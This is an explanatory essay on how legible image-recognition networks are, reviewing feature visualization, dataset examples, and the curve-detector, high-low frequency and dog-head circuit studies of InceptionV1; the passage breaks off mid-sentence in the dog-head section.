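# How legible are vision networks? The evidence from feature visualization and circuits

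## What legibility means and how researchers looked for it

An image-recognition network is a program that takes in a grid of pixels and guesses what the picture shows. Nobody writes its rules by hand. Instead, training adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the guesses match the labels on a large collection of photographs. The finished weights come with no explanation of how they produce the guesses, and interpretability researchers try to supply one. Some start with the smallest parts, picking a single internal unit and finding out whether a person can make sense of it.

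A unit is legible when a person can state what it responds to and predict its response to new images. Prediction is the harder requirement. People can find something in common among any nine images, so a description is useful only if it also holds for images that weren't used to write it.

### InceptionV1, the network behind most of the evidence

Much of the early work studied one network, which interpretability researchers mostly call InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* under the name GoogLeNet. It was their entry to that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The weights listed in the paper's layer table add up to about 6.8 million, which is small by later standards.

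The input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. The first layer slides 64 filters across it, each 7 × 7 pixels, moving two pixels at a time. This produces a 112 × 112 grid with 64 numbers at each position, one per filter. One filter's outputs across the whole grid form a channel. In this literature a "neuron" usually means a whole channel, so a curve-detecting neuron detects curves at every position. Later layers have smaller grids and more channels. The layer mixed3a has 256 channels on a 28 × 28 grid, and the last such layer, mixed5b, has 1,024 on a 7 × 7 grid. An averaging step and one more set of weights turn this layer's output into 1,000 class scores.

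A neuron at one position depends only on a patch of the original image, called its receptive field. This patch is 7 pixels wide in the first layer and grows with depth, because each layer takes input from a neighbourhood of the layer below. Early neurons can therefore respond to edges but not to a whole dog.

The arithmetic between layers is simple. If $a_i(p)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at position $p$, a neuron $j$ in the next layer computes

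$$a_j(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i \sum_d w_{ij}(d)\, a_i(p+d)\Big)$$

where $d$ runs over nearby offsets and $b_j$ is a constant. The weights $w_{ij}$ between two neurons therefore form a small grid, 5 × 5 for instance. A positive entry means that activity at that offset excites the later neuron, and a negative entry means that it inhibits it. Taking the maximum with zero is the ReLU, which turns every negative total into silence.

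### Feature visualization

First-layer weights are easy to inspect because they can be displayed as small images, but deeper neurons take their input from other neurons, so their weights can't be viewed this way. To study these deeper neurons, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* to hold the trained network fixed and search for the image that most strongly activates a chosen unit.

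$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $h_{ij}$ for the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, and $x$ for the image. The condition $\|x\|=\rho$ fixes the image's overall intensity, so the search cannot increase the activation merely by raising the contrast.

The search begins with random pixels. The computer calculates the gradient, which shows how much the unit's activation would rise if each pixel were made slightly brighter. It nudges all the pixels in the direction of the gradient, rescales the image, and repeats until the activation stops rising. Erhan and colleagues ran this from nine random starts on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. Most starts led to roughly the same picture, which surprised them because the activation could have had many peaks. On 20 × 20 patches, different starts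 led to different pictures. They doubted that deep units would still produce simple pictures with much larger images, though they had some hope for convolutional networks.

The plain search fails differently on InceptionV1. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that it produces images full of fine-grained noise, which activate the neuron strongly but don't look like anything recognisable. The search can adjust about 150,000 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image, and the objective rewards only higher activation, not resemblance to a photograph, so the result can include patterns that never occur in real images. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small deliberate changes that make a network misclassify them. The architecture also contributes to the noise. A filter that moves two pixels at a time covers some pixels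 more often than others, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and InceptionV1 halves the width and height of its grid five times. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert said that they did not fully understand why the noise forms.

The cure is regularization, meaning any added pressure toward natural-looking images. They sorted the options into three families:

- Frequency penalties punish differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image as it develops. They remove noise, and some genuine edges along with it.
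- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns which survive the jostling accumulate.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but it becomes hard to tell which parts came from the neuron and which from the generator.

Their own recipe used the second family together with a change of coordinates. In symbols it amounts to

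$$z^* = \arg\max_z\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[a_i(t(x(z)))\big]$$

where $z$ describes the image as a sum of waves with the colours decorrelated, $x(z)$ is the image those waves make, and $t$ is a random small transformation. The optimizer took 2,560 steps, and at each one the image shifted by up to 16 pixels, changed size by up to 5%, turned by up to 5 degrees and shifted again by up to 8 pixels. Most of the article's pictures came out of this.

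So a feature visualization depends on both the neuron and the regularizer, and researchers chose the regularizer partly by judging which pictures looked better. Later critics ran experiments to test whether people were right to trust the pictures.

### Dataset examples, and the trouble with the top ones

An older method needs no optimization. Researchers run a large set of photographs through the network, record how strongly each one activates the unit, and look at the results, which are called dataset examples. Unlike synthetic images, dataset examples show what the unit does on real input. On their own, they cannot separate what activates the unit from what usually appears with it, because each photograph contains many other things.

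Researchers can use each method to correct the other. For neuron 143 in layer mixed4a, the optimized image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then added a term to the objective that encouraged several images to differ from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, which pointed to fur texture instead. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

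Researchers often look only at the few images that activate a neuron most strongly, which can mislead them. *Curve Detectors* gives an example from InceptionV1. Many of the images that most strongly activate neuron 379 in mixed3b are clocks, so someone who saw only those images might conclude that the neuron detects clocks. The paper's evidence indicates that it detects curves, including the rims of clocks. The top images are also unrepresentative. This neuron is active in only 11% of cases across the dataset, and strong activations are orders of magnitude rarer than weak ones. A neuron could respond to one kind of thing at its peak and to another at the weaker activations that are far more common. Cammarata and colleagues therefore sampled images from the whole range of activations, including images that inhibit the neuron.

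The sentences that most activate a neuron in a language model can suggest different meanings depending on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron in BERT, a widely used language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora posts were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and mostly began with a date, and those from novels suggested a third reading. Across four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

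In that experiment, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets taken from neurons but in only 4 of 29 random sets, so the patterns were real. But they also found one in 27 of 33 sets taken from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. A clear theme among a unit's top ten examples is therefore not evidence that the unit has a special role in the network. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the effect partly to the datasets, each of which occupied its own region of the model's internal space. Their results don't directly measure vision models, but the same problem could arise with ImageNet, which also covers a narrow slice of the world and contains unusually many dogs.

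### The claims of *Zoom In*

In March 2020 a team at OpenAI made the optimistic case in its strongest form. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put forward three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer (a single neuron is the simplest case), and people can study and understand them rigorously.
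2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these too.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

The second claim depends on the first. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 talk, Olah compared the unanalysed network to code whose variables have not yet been defined, because a weight between two neurons has no readable meaning until somebody knows what both neurons detect.

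Besides making the three claims, the team wrote that thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons had led them to believe "the typical case" is an understandable neuron or, in some cases, an understandable direction. They cautioned that understandable does not mean simple, and that many neurons had baffled them at first. They acknowledged that the field was divided, with sceptics arguing that networks mostly track texture or that seemingly meaningful neurons had been misread. They described their evidence for universality as only anecdotal.

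Allowing for directions as well as single neurons makes the claim much harder to refute. A layer such as mixed3b has 480 neurons, which a team can check one at a time, but it has infinitely many directions. If a neuron makes no sense, a defender of the claim can always reply that the right direction has not been found yet.

Some neurons respond to unrelated things. Neuron 55 in layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property that cats and cars share and concluded that there was none, because the visualizations show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. They call such neurons polysemantic. A neuron that responds to dog heads facing either left or right is not polysemantic, because its inputs are all instances of one thing.

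Given a complete list of what neuron 55 responds to, a person could still predict roughly when it will fire, but couldn't tell from its firing what is in the picture. The problem is worse in circuits. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can read them separately. Olah and colleagues suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

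### Why the answer mattered

Some of the people doing this work hoped it would make AI systems safer. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), reports that Olah saw four ways interpretability could help. The post ranks auditing as the most important, because inspecting a system before deployment gives its developers a "mulligan", or free second try. That hope depends heavily on how much of a system is legible, since an auditor who can read only a third of it, and cannot tell in advance which third, has little reason to call the rest harmless.

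### Four questions inside "legible by default"

A selection effect is a bias that arises when researchers choose which cases to report because those cases are legible. If a team inspects 10,000 neurons and publishes the ten clearest, those ten will look clear whether 5% or 95% of the neurons are legible, so readers can't use them to estimate the percentage. The same bias can arise from choosing which images to show for a neuron or which network to study. None of this requires bad faith. *Feature Visualization* states in a caption that its pictures of random directions were hand-picked for interpretability, and its appendix shows every channel of the network, which is the right way to avoid selection among neurons. But a reader who remembers only the main figures of such an article will overestimate how legible the network is.

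Selection is a bigger problem for some questions than for others, and "legible by default" combines four questions that need different evidence.

One thoroughly tested neuron is enough to show that legible units exist, even if researchers picked it for its clarity. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard they tried to disprove their own description of it.

Selected examples can't show how common legible neurons are. That requires a complete count or a random sample, and even a count needs careful interpretation. According to Olah's slides, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". The remaining 7,000 include some that the team had tried and failed to understand and others that nobody had yet studied closely.

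*How much of the network's computation do legible neurons carry out?* Legible neurons could be common while much of the computation still depends on weak activations, small weights, or features spread thinly over many neurons. Even for curve detectors, the best-understood family, Olah and colleagues mention many smaller incoming weights whose role they did not know.

*Do they recur in other networks?* If not, researchers must start again with each new model, and findings about InceptionV1 may apply only to that network. Olah had already warned in his slides that some networks trained to play Atari games, unlike typical networks trained on ImageNet, seemed largely not to learn features that track anything meaningful.

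## Curve detectors, the most thoroughly tested case

Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines and boundaries. Gorton (2024), who re-examined the network with newer methods, described them as probably its best-characterised neurons. Most of what researchers know about them comes from two articles by the OpenAI team. *Curve Detectors* covers what the neurons respond to, and *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, covers how the weights produce that behaviour.

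The team deliberately chose curves as a middle case between edges and complex objects. Researchers broadly agree that first-layer neurons detect edges, but many doubt reports of neurons that detect ears or faces. A program can draw a curve at any angle and size, which makes controlled experiments easy. The layer containing the curve detectors is also shallow enough for a person to follow every connection back to the pixels. These are good reasons to start with curves, but they also suggest that curves are easier to understand than most of what the network contains.

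### Ten neurons and four claims

Each neuron responds most strongly to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at one orientation, and its response weakens as the curve rotates away from that orientation. Orientation means the direction in which the curve bulges, so it covers a full 360 degrees. For example, an arch rotated by 180 degrees becomes a bowl. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, but the actual spacing is less regular.

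Olah and colleagues define curve detectors narrowly. They exclude the many neurons that use curves to detect some larger shape, such as a circle, a spiral or an S-bend, and those that respond to lines or sharp corners.

It is fairly easy to show that when one of the ten fires strongly, the image contains a curve. Cammarata and colleagues made four claims that go further:

- *Causality:* the neuron responds to the curve itself and not to something that tends to accompany curves.
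- *Generality:* it responds to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- *Purity:* it is not polysemantic and has no meaningful secondary function.
- *Family:* together, the ten neurons cover every orientation.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for this account. Four concern the neurons' behaviour, using optimized images, photographs, drawn curves and rotated photographs. The other three concern the neurons' incoming weights, their outgoing weights, and a replacement written by hand.

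### Optimized images and photographs

Optimizing an image to activate a curve neuron reliably produces curves. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so objects that happen to contain curves, such as clocks or wheels, can't explain the result. Cammarata and colleagues still got only curves when they added the diversity term. If the neuron had responded equally strongly to two things, as one neuron does to cats and cars, the images would probably have included both.

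The optimized images show small lines sticking out at right angles from the curve, an odd effect that the team named combing. It might arise because many curved objects have such lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. It might also help the neurons detect fur, or be a side effect of a convenient way to wire up a curve detector. The team did not favour any of these explanations. The label "curve detector" is therefore slightly incomplete, because it leaves out combing, which has not yet been explained.

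Optimized images show only the extreme of a neuron's behaviour. To study the rest of neuron 379's range, the team sorted photographs by the neuron's value before the ReLU. That value averages about −200, well below zero, the point at which the neuron begins to fire.

| Total before the ReLU | What the photographs contain |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the optimized image |
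| Weakly positive | Flawed curves: too flat, at the wrong angle, or with some other defect |
| Near zero | Mostly straight lines or no arc at all, with some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation |

The images that excite the neuron weakly are mostly worse versions of the ones that excite it strongly. This is evidence against a common second trigger, which would have added a separate kind of image to the weakly exciting ones.

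To find out which part of each photograph the neuron had responded to, the team used attribution. Because the neuron's total is a weighted sum of activations in the layer below, a program can list the terms of the sum one by one. In the notation of the previous section, neuron $i$ at offset $d$ contributes

$$c_i(d) = w_{ij}(d)\, a_i(p+d)$$

to neuron $j$ at position $p$. The team then ran feature visualization on these contributions, which produced drawings of whatever had raised or lowered the total. The drawings showed curves.

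In the most laborious test, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one had activated neuron 379. The team had drawn a fixed number of images from each band of activation so that the sample would include enough of the rare strong activations. Cammarata sorted the images into curves at the right orientation, imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45 degrees off) and unrelated images with no curve. The labels separated cleanly by activation.

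Even so, many images that activated the neuron had neither of the two matching labels. The team ran attribution on these images and found faint curves in many of them. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages and could not tell faint curves from illusions. The team concluded that in these cases neuron 379 seems to be "a superhuman curve detector".

That may be right, but this step was not blind. The researchers went back to the images that disagreed with their hypothesis, using a tool that builds its drawings from the features feeding the neuron, which are mostly lines and smaller curves. The evidence would have been stronger if a second person had judged the photographs without the tool.

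How selective the neuron looks also depends on how the cases are weighted. The neuron rarely fires strongly, so if every case counts equally, it fired weakly or not at all on most of the images labelled as curves. The team attributed this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They did not report recall, the share of all curves that the neuron detects, because errors among the enormous number of cases with little or no firing would have dominated it.

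Instead they weighted each firing by its strength. If $p(a)$ is how often activation $a$ occurs, and $s(a)$ is the fraction of images at that level with the label "curve" or "imperfect curve", the calculation amounts to

$$\text{share due to curves} = \frac{\int a\,p(a)\,s(a)\,da}{\int a\,p(a)\,da}$$

taken over positive activations. The answer was 55%. So 45% of the neuron's output came from photographs in which the labeller had not seen a matching curve. Cammarata and colleagues put the remainder down to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The purity claim depends on their being right about this, since any weak second function would be somewhere in that 45%. It also rests on one neuron of the ten and on one labeller, who was an author of the article.

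### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Photographs don't come with measurements of radius and angle, so the team drew their own curves, as neuroscientists do when they study vision in animals. They varied orientation and curvature and recorded the response to every combination. Simple drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Responses were strongest when the drawing was close in orientation and curvature to the curve in the optimized image. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

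Of all the tests in *Curve Detectors*, the one using drawn curves comes closest to the definition of legibility. A person who believes that neuron 379 detects curves at a given angle can predict which drawings should excite it, and then check. The drawings also leave out objects that contain curves, such as clocks or wheels, so the surroundings can't explain the response.

The neurons respond to curves with such a wide range of radii that they even respond somewhat to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, within a narrow range of angles. This meant they might be responding to anything with the right orientation. The team tested this with corners, each made of two straight lines. A neuron responded when either line matched the tangent of its preferred curve, and responded most when the whole corner came closest to that curve. The team then rounded the corner in stages, and the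 peak response rose at each stage. So the neurons do detect curves, though they also respond more weakly to lines and corners.

The drawings also showed that, in places, a barely visible change in angle or curvature moved a detector's activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues called the detectors fragile and saw the same problem in edge detectors as early as the second layer. They had varied only these two properties, and suspected that someone who could alter every pixel would find worse cases. A person can roughly predict how a neuron will respond to an ordinary new curve, but the prediction can be badly wrong for an image chosen to break it.

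To test the neurons as a family, the team rotated photographs that excited one of them. As a photograph turned, that neuron's response fell along a bell-shaped curve and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. Rotation doesn't change a photograph's subject or colours, so the response would not have moved from one neuron to the next if the ten neurons had been detecting ten different curved objects.

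The ten curve detectors leave gaps in the circle of orientations, two large ones near the top and smaller ones at the bottom. "Double curve" neurons, which each respond at two orientations, help fill these gaps. Gorton later found features for missing orientations, and *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the separate neurons as a fractured view of one continuous structure.

The choice of layer also makes the result look a little better. InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers, and those in mixed3b are the cleanest. In the two layers before it, curve neurons also respond weakly to the opposite orientation, which the team called an echo. In the next layer, mixed4a, neuron 406 looks like an upward-facing curve detector with confusing extra responses at two other angles. Its responses to photographs suggest that it instead detects the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata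 and colleagues gave this neuron as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

### How the weights compute a curve

Behavioural tests can miss a trigger that nobody thought to try. But anything that excites a neuron has to reach it through its incoming weights, so someone who understood all of those weights would not need to guess what excites it.

*Curve Circuits* traces the computation through five layers. The first contains Gabor filters, which respond to small patches of light and dark stripes at a particular angle. Neurons in the next layer combine these into rough lines, and later neurons combine the rough lines into cleaner lines and small early curves. The ten neurons in mixed3b then combine lines and early curves into full curves. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar progression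 from lines to curves in a network with a very different design.

In the last step, a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector in mixed3a to the full detector in mixed3b with the same orientation. Olah and colleagues show that the positive weights in this grid form a curve, with zero or slightly negative weights around them. The full detector therefore receives a large total input when the early detector is active at each point along an arc. In effect, it checks for a small "tangent curve" at every point of the larger one.

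One early detector can do this along the whole arc because the curve turns so little within the 5 × 5 grid. Mixed3a has 28 positions across an image 224 pixels wide, so neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart and the grid spans 32 pixels from its first column to its last. Over that distance, a curve with a radius of 60 pixels turns by roughly 31 degrees, so a detector that tolerates moderate changes in angle will keep firing from one end to the other. If the detector's orientation is slightly off, it will match one end of the arc better, and the weights are often stronger there.

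Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. An arch and a bowl have the same tangent where they touch, so a neuron that only added up short line segments could confuse them. The negative weights let the neuron distinguish the two, and probably also explain why the echoes found in mixed3a are absent from mixed3b.

The pattern repeats for each orientation, with the weights rotated to match. Let $w_{\varphi\theta}(d)$ be the weight at offset $d$ from an early detector with orientation $\varphi$ to a full detector with orientation $\theta$, and let $R_\alpha$ be a rotation by the angle $\alpha$. Then

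$$w_{\varphi+\alpha,\,\theta+\alpha}(R_\alpha d) \approx w_{\varphi\theta}(d)$$

Rotating both neurons by the same angle rotates the weights between them. Olah and colleagues call a circuit with this property equivariant. Two families of ten evenly spaced neurons have 100 grids of weights between them, but if the rule held exactly, ten grids would determine the other 90. Across the whole curve circuit, equivariance reduces the amount people have to understand about fifty-fold.

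The symmetry among the curve detectors is also evidence that the researchers interpreted the weights correctly. InceptionV1's architecture repeats each neuron across image positions but not across rotations, so the rotated copies emerged from training. If the researchers had imposed a false interpretation on one neuron's weights, it would be odd for the same interpretation to fit the other nine once their weights were rotated.

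The 5 × 5 grids are a slight simplification. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* explains that some neurons in these layers receive their input in two steps. One set of weights reduces the previous layer to a much smaller number of channels, and a 5 × 5 set then combines those channels. The published pictures multiply the two sets together and omit the ReLU between them, so they may show a connection that the ReLU blocks for a particular image. The attribution drawings involve the same approximation because they treat the total as a plain weighted sum of mixed3a activations.

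With that reservation, the incoming weights make a second strong trigger unlikely, and Olah and colleagues saw nothing that suggested one. The outgoing weights are evidence that later layers use these neurons as curve detectors. This matters because a label could describe a neuron's responses accurately even if later layers used its output for some other purpose. The later neurons that draw on curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and they use the curves in the expected way. For instance, a circle detector should be excited by an arch above its centre and a bowl below it.

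Researchers named those later neurons with the same methods they used for the curve detectors, so a fault in the methods could affect both sets of labels. Such a fault would less easily explain the spatial arrangement of the weights, because that arrangement has to fit the geometry of the shapes.

### A handwritten replacement

The remaining argument is that the team could build curve detectors themselves. Olah's slides describe a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in the curve detectors. He called it a "clean room" reimplementation, the software engineering term for rebuilding a program without copying its code. The team derived the weights from their understanding of the algorithm, not from InceptionV1's learned values.

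*Curve Circuits* compares the artificial neurons with the learned ones on drawn curves. The artificial neurons approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations, but they do worse when colours and textures vary, which the learned neurons handle well.

The team also put the handwritten neurons into InceptionV1 in place of the learned ones. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, describes the swap as having "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. Nanda puts no number on this, and without one it is hard to know how impressed to be. The ten neurons make up about 2% of the 480 in mixed3b. If deleting them barely reduces accuracy, even a poor replacement will leave performance mostly intact. The useful quantity is the fraction of the lost accuracy that the replacement restores:

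$$r = \frac{A_{\text{replaced}} - A_{\text{deleted}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{deleted}}}$$

Here $A$ is the network's accuracy with the neurons replaced, deleted or left alone. A value near 1 would be strong evidence, provided deletion lowered accuracy by enough to measure reliably.

Even without that figure, the drawn-curve comparison shows that the described algorithm does detect curves. This rules out the possibility that the explanation sounds convincing but wouldn't work in practice. The comparison alone can't show that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm, because different programs can produce the same output. The learned weights provide evidence that it does, and each argument makes up for a weakness in the other.

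Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, uses the curve study as a representative example of what philosophers of science call mechanistic explanation. Investigators break a system into parts, work out what each part does, and then recombine what they have learned into a working model. Rabiza treats the last stage as optional, and many explanations stop before it, but the curve study included it.

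The learned curve detectors respond to curves across many colours and textures, while the handwritten ones do so much less reliably. So the learned circuit must contain something beyond the handwritten algorithm that makes it robust to changes in colour and texture.

### The weights left over

Each of the many smaller weights that Olah and colleagues could not explain has little effect, but many small inputs can add up to more than a few large ones. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) raised this problem about published circuit diagrams in general in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. They asked what justifies picking out a few connections into a neuron, and how much of the neuron's behaviour survives without the rest.

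The study compared a neuron's activations on 2,000 ImageNet photographs before and after removing some of the kernels leading to it through all the earlier layers. A kernel here is the small grid of weights between two neurons. Each test kept between 0.1% and 99% of the kernels and set the rest to zero, without retraining the network. The study covered 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of five networks, including an Inception model.

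Some neurons responded in much the same way after most of the kernels leading to them were removed. For one neuron in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, a circuit of just 13 of the 12,864 kernels produced activations highly correlated with the originals. Other neurons deteriorated quickly as kernels were removed. A simple diagram can therefore capture nearly everything about one neuron but miss much of another, and nobody can tell which without testing.

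Hamblin and colleagues also found that keeping the kernels with the largest weights worked worse than keeping those with the highest gradient-based scores, which estimate how much each kernel affects the neuron on real images. A small weight can matter a great deal if its input neuron is often very active, so size alone is a poor reason to ignore a weight. Hamblin and colleagues picked neurons at random, so their results don't establish whether small weights can be ignored in the curve detectors. The best evidence on that is the handwritten version, which detects curves without reproducing every learned weight but is less robust than the learned version.

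Together, the seven arguments make it very hard to deny that these ten neurons detect curves. Causality is the best supported of the four claims, since optimized images, drawings and weights all support it. Generality holds up well in the tests of behaviour, though the handwritten circuit doesn't fully reproduce it. The family claim depends on the double curve neurons to fill its gaps. Purity is the least well supported, because a rare or weak second function could remain in the unmatched 45% of neuron 379's output or in the small weights. Olah and colleagues say their arguments do not fully exclude a rare secondary trigger.

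### The labour involved

Cammarata and colleagues first thought that studying the curve family would take a week. They spent months on it and eventually planned three papers, on behaviour, circuits and comparison between models. They had worried that ten neurons were too narrow a subject for one paper, but came to believe that a complete investigation would take a book.

At one month for every ten neurons, studying all of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons would take more than 80 years of work, and this family took longer than a month. The estimate also assumes that other neurons come in families that can be studied together. Rotated copies are especially common in the early layers, so symmetry may reduce the work less in deeper layers than it did here, where the reduction was fifty-fold.

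The team says most neurons don't need such close study. They say they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that feature visualizations and dataset examples usually reveal a neuron family's main function just as quickly. On this view, the months of work tested the quick method and supported it.

The curve-detector interpretation passed its tests, but the researchers had chosen this family of neurons partly because it was easy to study. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that in BERT, a quick look at the top examples can suggest a clear interpretation that fails on other data. To learn how often first impressions are right, researchers would have to record them for a random sample of neurons and then test each one as Cammarata and colleagues tested neuron 379.

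Some of those tests would be difficult to repeat on other features. In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List*, his guide to interpretability papers, Nanda calls the curve work a gold standard but says several of its techniques won't generalise. A few lines of code can draw a curve at any angle and radius, but for a neuron that seems to detect dog heads, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a 3D model from different angles. They concede that some of their methods take a lot of effort for features this abstract.

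## High-low frequency detectors and dog-head detectors

Curve detectors were an unsurprising find in InceptionV1, because neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals and it's easy to guess how a network could build curves out of edges. One could therefore object that researchers may find only the features they already have in mind. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) raised this objection themselves in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* and offered, as a counterexample, a family of neurons that nobody on the team had expected. A second case, a circuit for recognising dog heads, comes from deeper in the network, where sceptics doubt that neurons detect anything so meaningful.

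### Fine texture beside smooth texture

Fifteen of the 256 neurons in mixed3a are high-low frequency detectors, which fire when one side of their receptive field contains fine texture and the other side is smooth or blurred. "Frequency" here means spatial frequency, a measure of how rapidly brightness changes across an image. It is high in sharply focused feathers and low in an out-of-focus lawn.

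Olah and colleagues came across these neurons while working systematically through the early layers, and say the neurons confused them at first. In hindsight, the neurons' use is easy to guess. Cameras often blur the background, so a change from sharp to blurred is a clue that one object ends and something else begins.

Schubert and colleagues tested the neurons' behaviour with methods from the curve study. Optimized images always showed a contrast between two textures, even with the diversity term. The photographs that activated neuron 136 most strongly included a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background, but also the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen. The neurons can fire at a change of texture within an object, so they aren't simply boundary detectors. However, the curve study had shown that the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly can be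 a misleading sample.

The team also drew images with a texture of a different frequency on each side, varying the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the family covered the full circle. These responses show that a contrast in frequency is enough to excite the neurons. The test can't rule out that they also respond to something unrelated, because the drawings varied only the angle and the frequencies.

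The weights suggest that high-low frequency detectors get their direction from how their inputs are arranged in space. Earlier neurons seem to detect only how fine a texture is, rather than responding to texture contrasts in a particular direction and passing that direction on. Most inputs to neuron 110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The same two groups of earlier neurons feed every detector in the family, in different spatial arrangements.

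Schubert and colleagues checked the grouping with a matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights by a few repeated patterns. In the notation used for curve detectors, it amounts to

$$w_{ij}(d) \approx h_i\,S^H_j(d) + l_i\,S^L_j(d)$$

The nonnegative numbers $h_i$ and $l_i$ give the share of earlier neuron $i$ in the fine-texture group and the smooth-texture group, respectively. The maps $S^H_j$ and $S^L_j$ show where each group excites or inhibits detector $j$.

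A factorization into two parts will return two parts whatever the data, so finding two groups proves little. But the team then showed the groups drawn textures of a single frequency. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of the texture's orientation. The two maps are also close to opposites, which means that the detector computes roughly

$$a_j(p) \approx \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_d S^L_j(d)\,\big[L(p+d) - H(p+d)\big]\Big)$$

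where $L$ and $H$ are the total activity of the smooth-texture and fine-texture groups. The map $S^L_j$ is positive on one side and negative on the other, so smooth texture on the positive side raises the total, and so does fine texture on the negative side. If the two sides balance, a uniform texture of either kind cancels out.

InceptionV1's design could have made these groups look cleaner than they are, because its weights have a two-step structure that closely resembles the factorization. The team acknowledged this and found similar groups in other networks that lack this structure.

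Neuron 181 in the layer below already detects texture contrasts, so it can be used to test the first explanation. If it passed its direction on to detector 70, its weights to that detector should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, it contributes much as the other fine-texture neurons do. The fine-texture group also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may be why those colours appear on the textured side of the optimized images. The label "high-low frequency" doesn't cover this colour response.

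In the next layer, mixed3b, neuron 345 detects vertical boundaries. High-low frequency detectors excite it along a vertical line, whichever side has the finer texture, and it combines their input with signals for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Other neurons receive negative weights from these detectors, so a change of texture inhibits them. Schubert and colleagues ranked mixed3b neurons by the overall strength of their weights from high-low frequency detectors, and eight of the top 20 help to detect boundaries. They consider boundary detection the main use of high-low frequency detectors, though the detectors also feed neurons for bumps, curves and textures.

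Researchers can find a feature they weren't looking for, and the evidence for their description is good. But someone still had to be able to put the feature into words, and researchers are unlikely to write an article about a neuron whose trigger has no short description.

### Dog heads facing left and right

The dog-head circuit runs through four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. About a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so it is no surprise that many of InceptionV1's neurons respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues found that over three layers some of these neurons respond to heads facing left, or to parts of them, while others respond to the mirror images. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step. Both pathways then excite the neurons at the end of the circuit, which respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. They called this pattern "unioning over cases".

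A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and suppose that each pathway subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the other's evidence. The merged response is then

$$h = \max(0,\; l - \alpha r) + \max(0,\; r - \alpha l)$$

A clear left-facing head makes $l$ large and $r$ small, so $h$ is close to $l$. If $\alpha$ is 1, the formula reduces to $|l - r|$, so equal evidence for both directions produces no response. This is why Olah and colleagues say the circuit behaves somewhat like XOR ("one or the other but not both"), although the learned weights are less regular than the formula.

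A network could ignore pose in a much simpler way. A single neuron could add up the evidence for eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in its receptive field:

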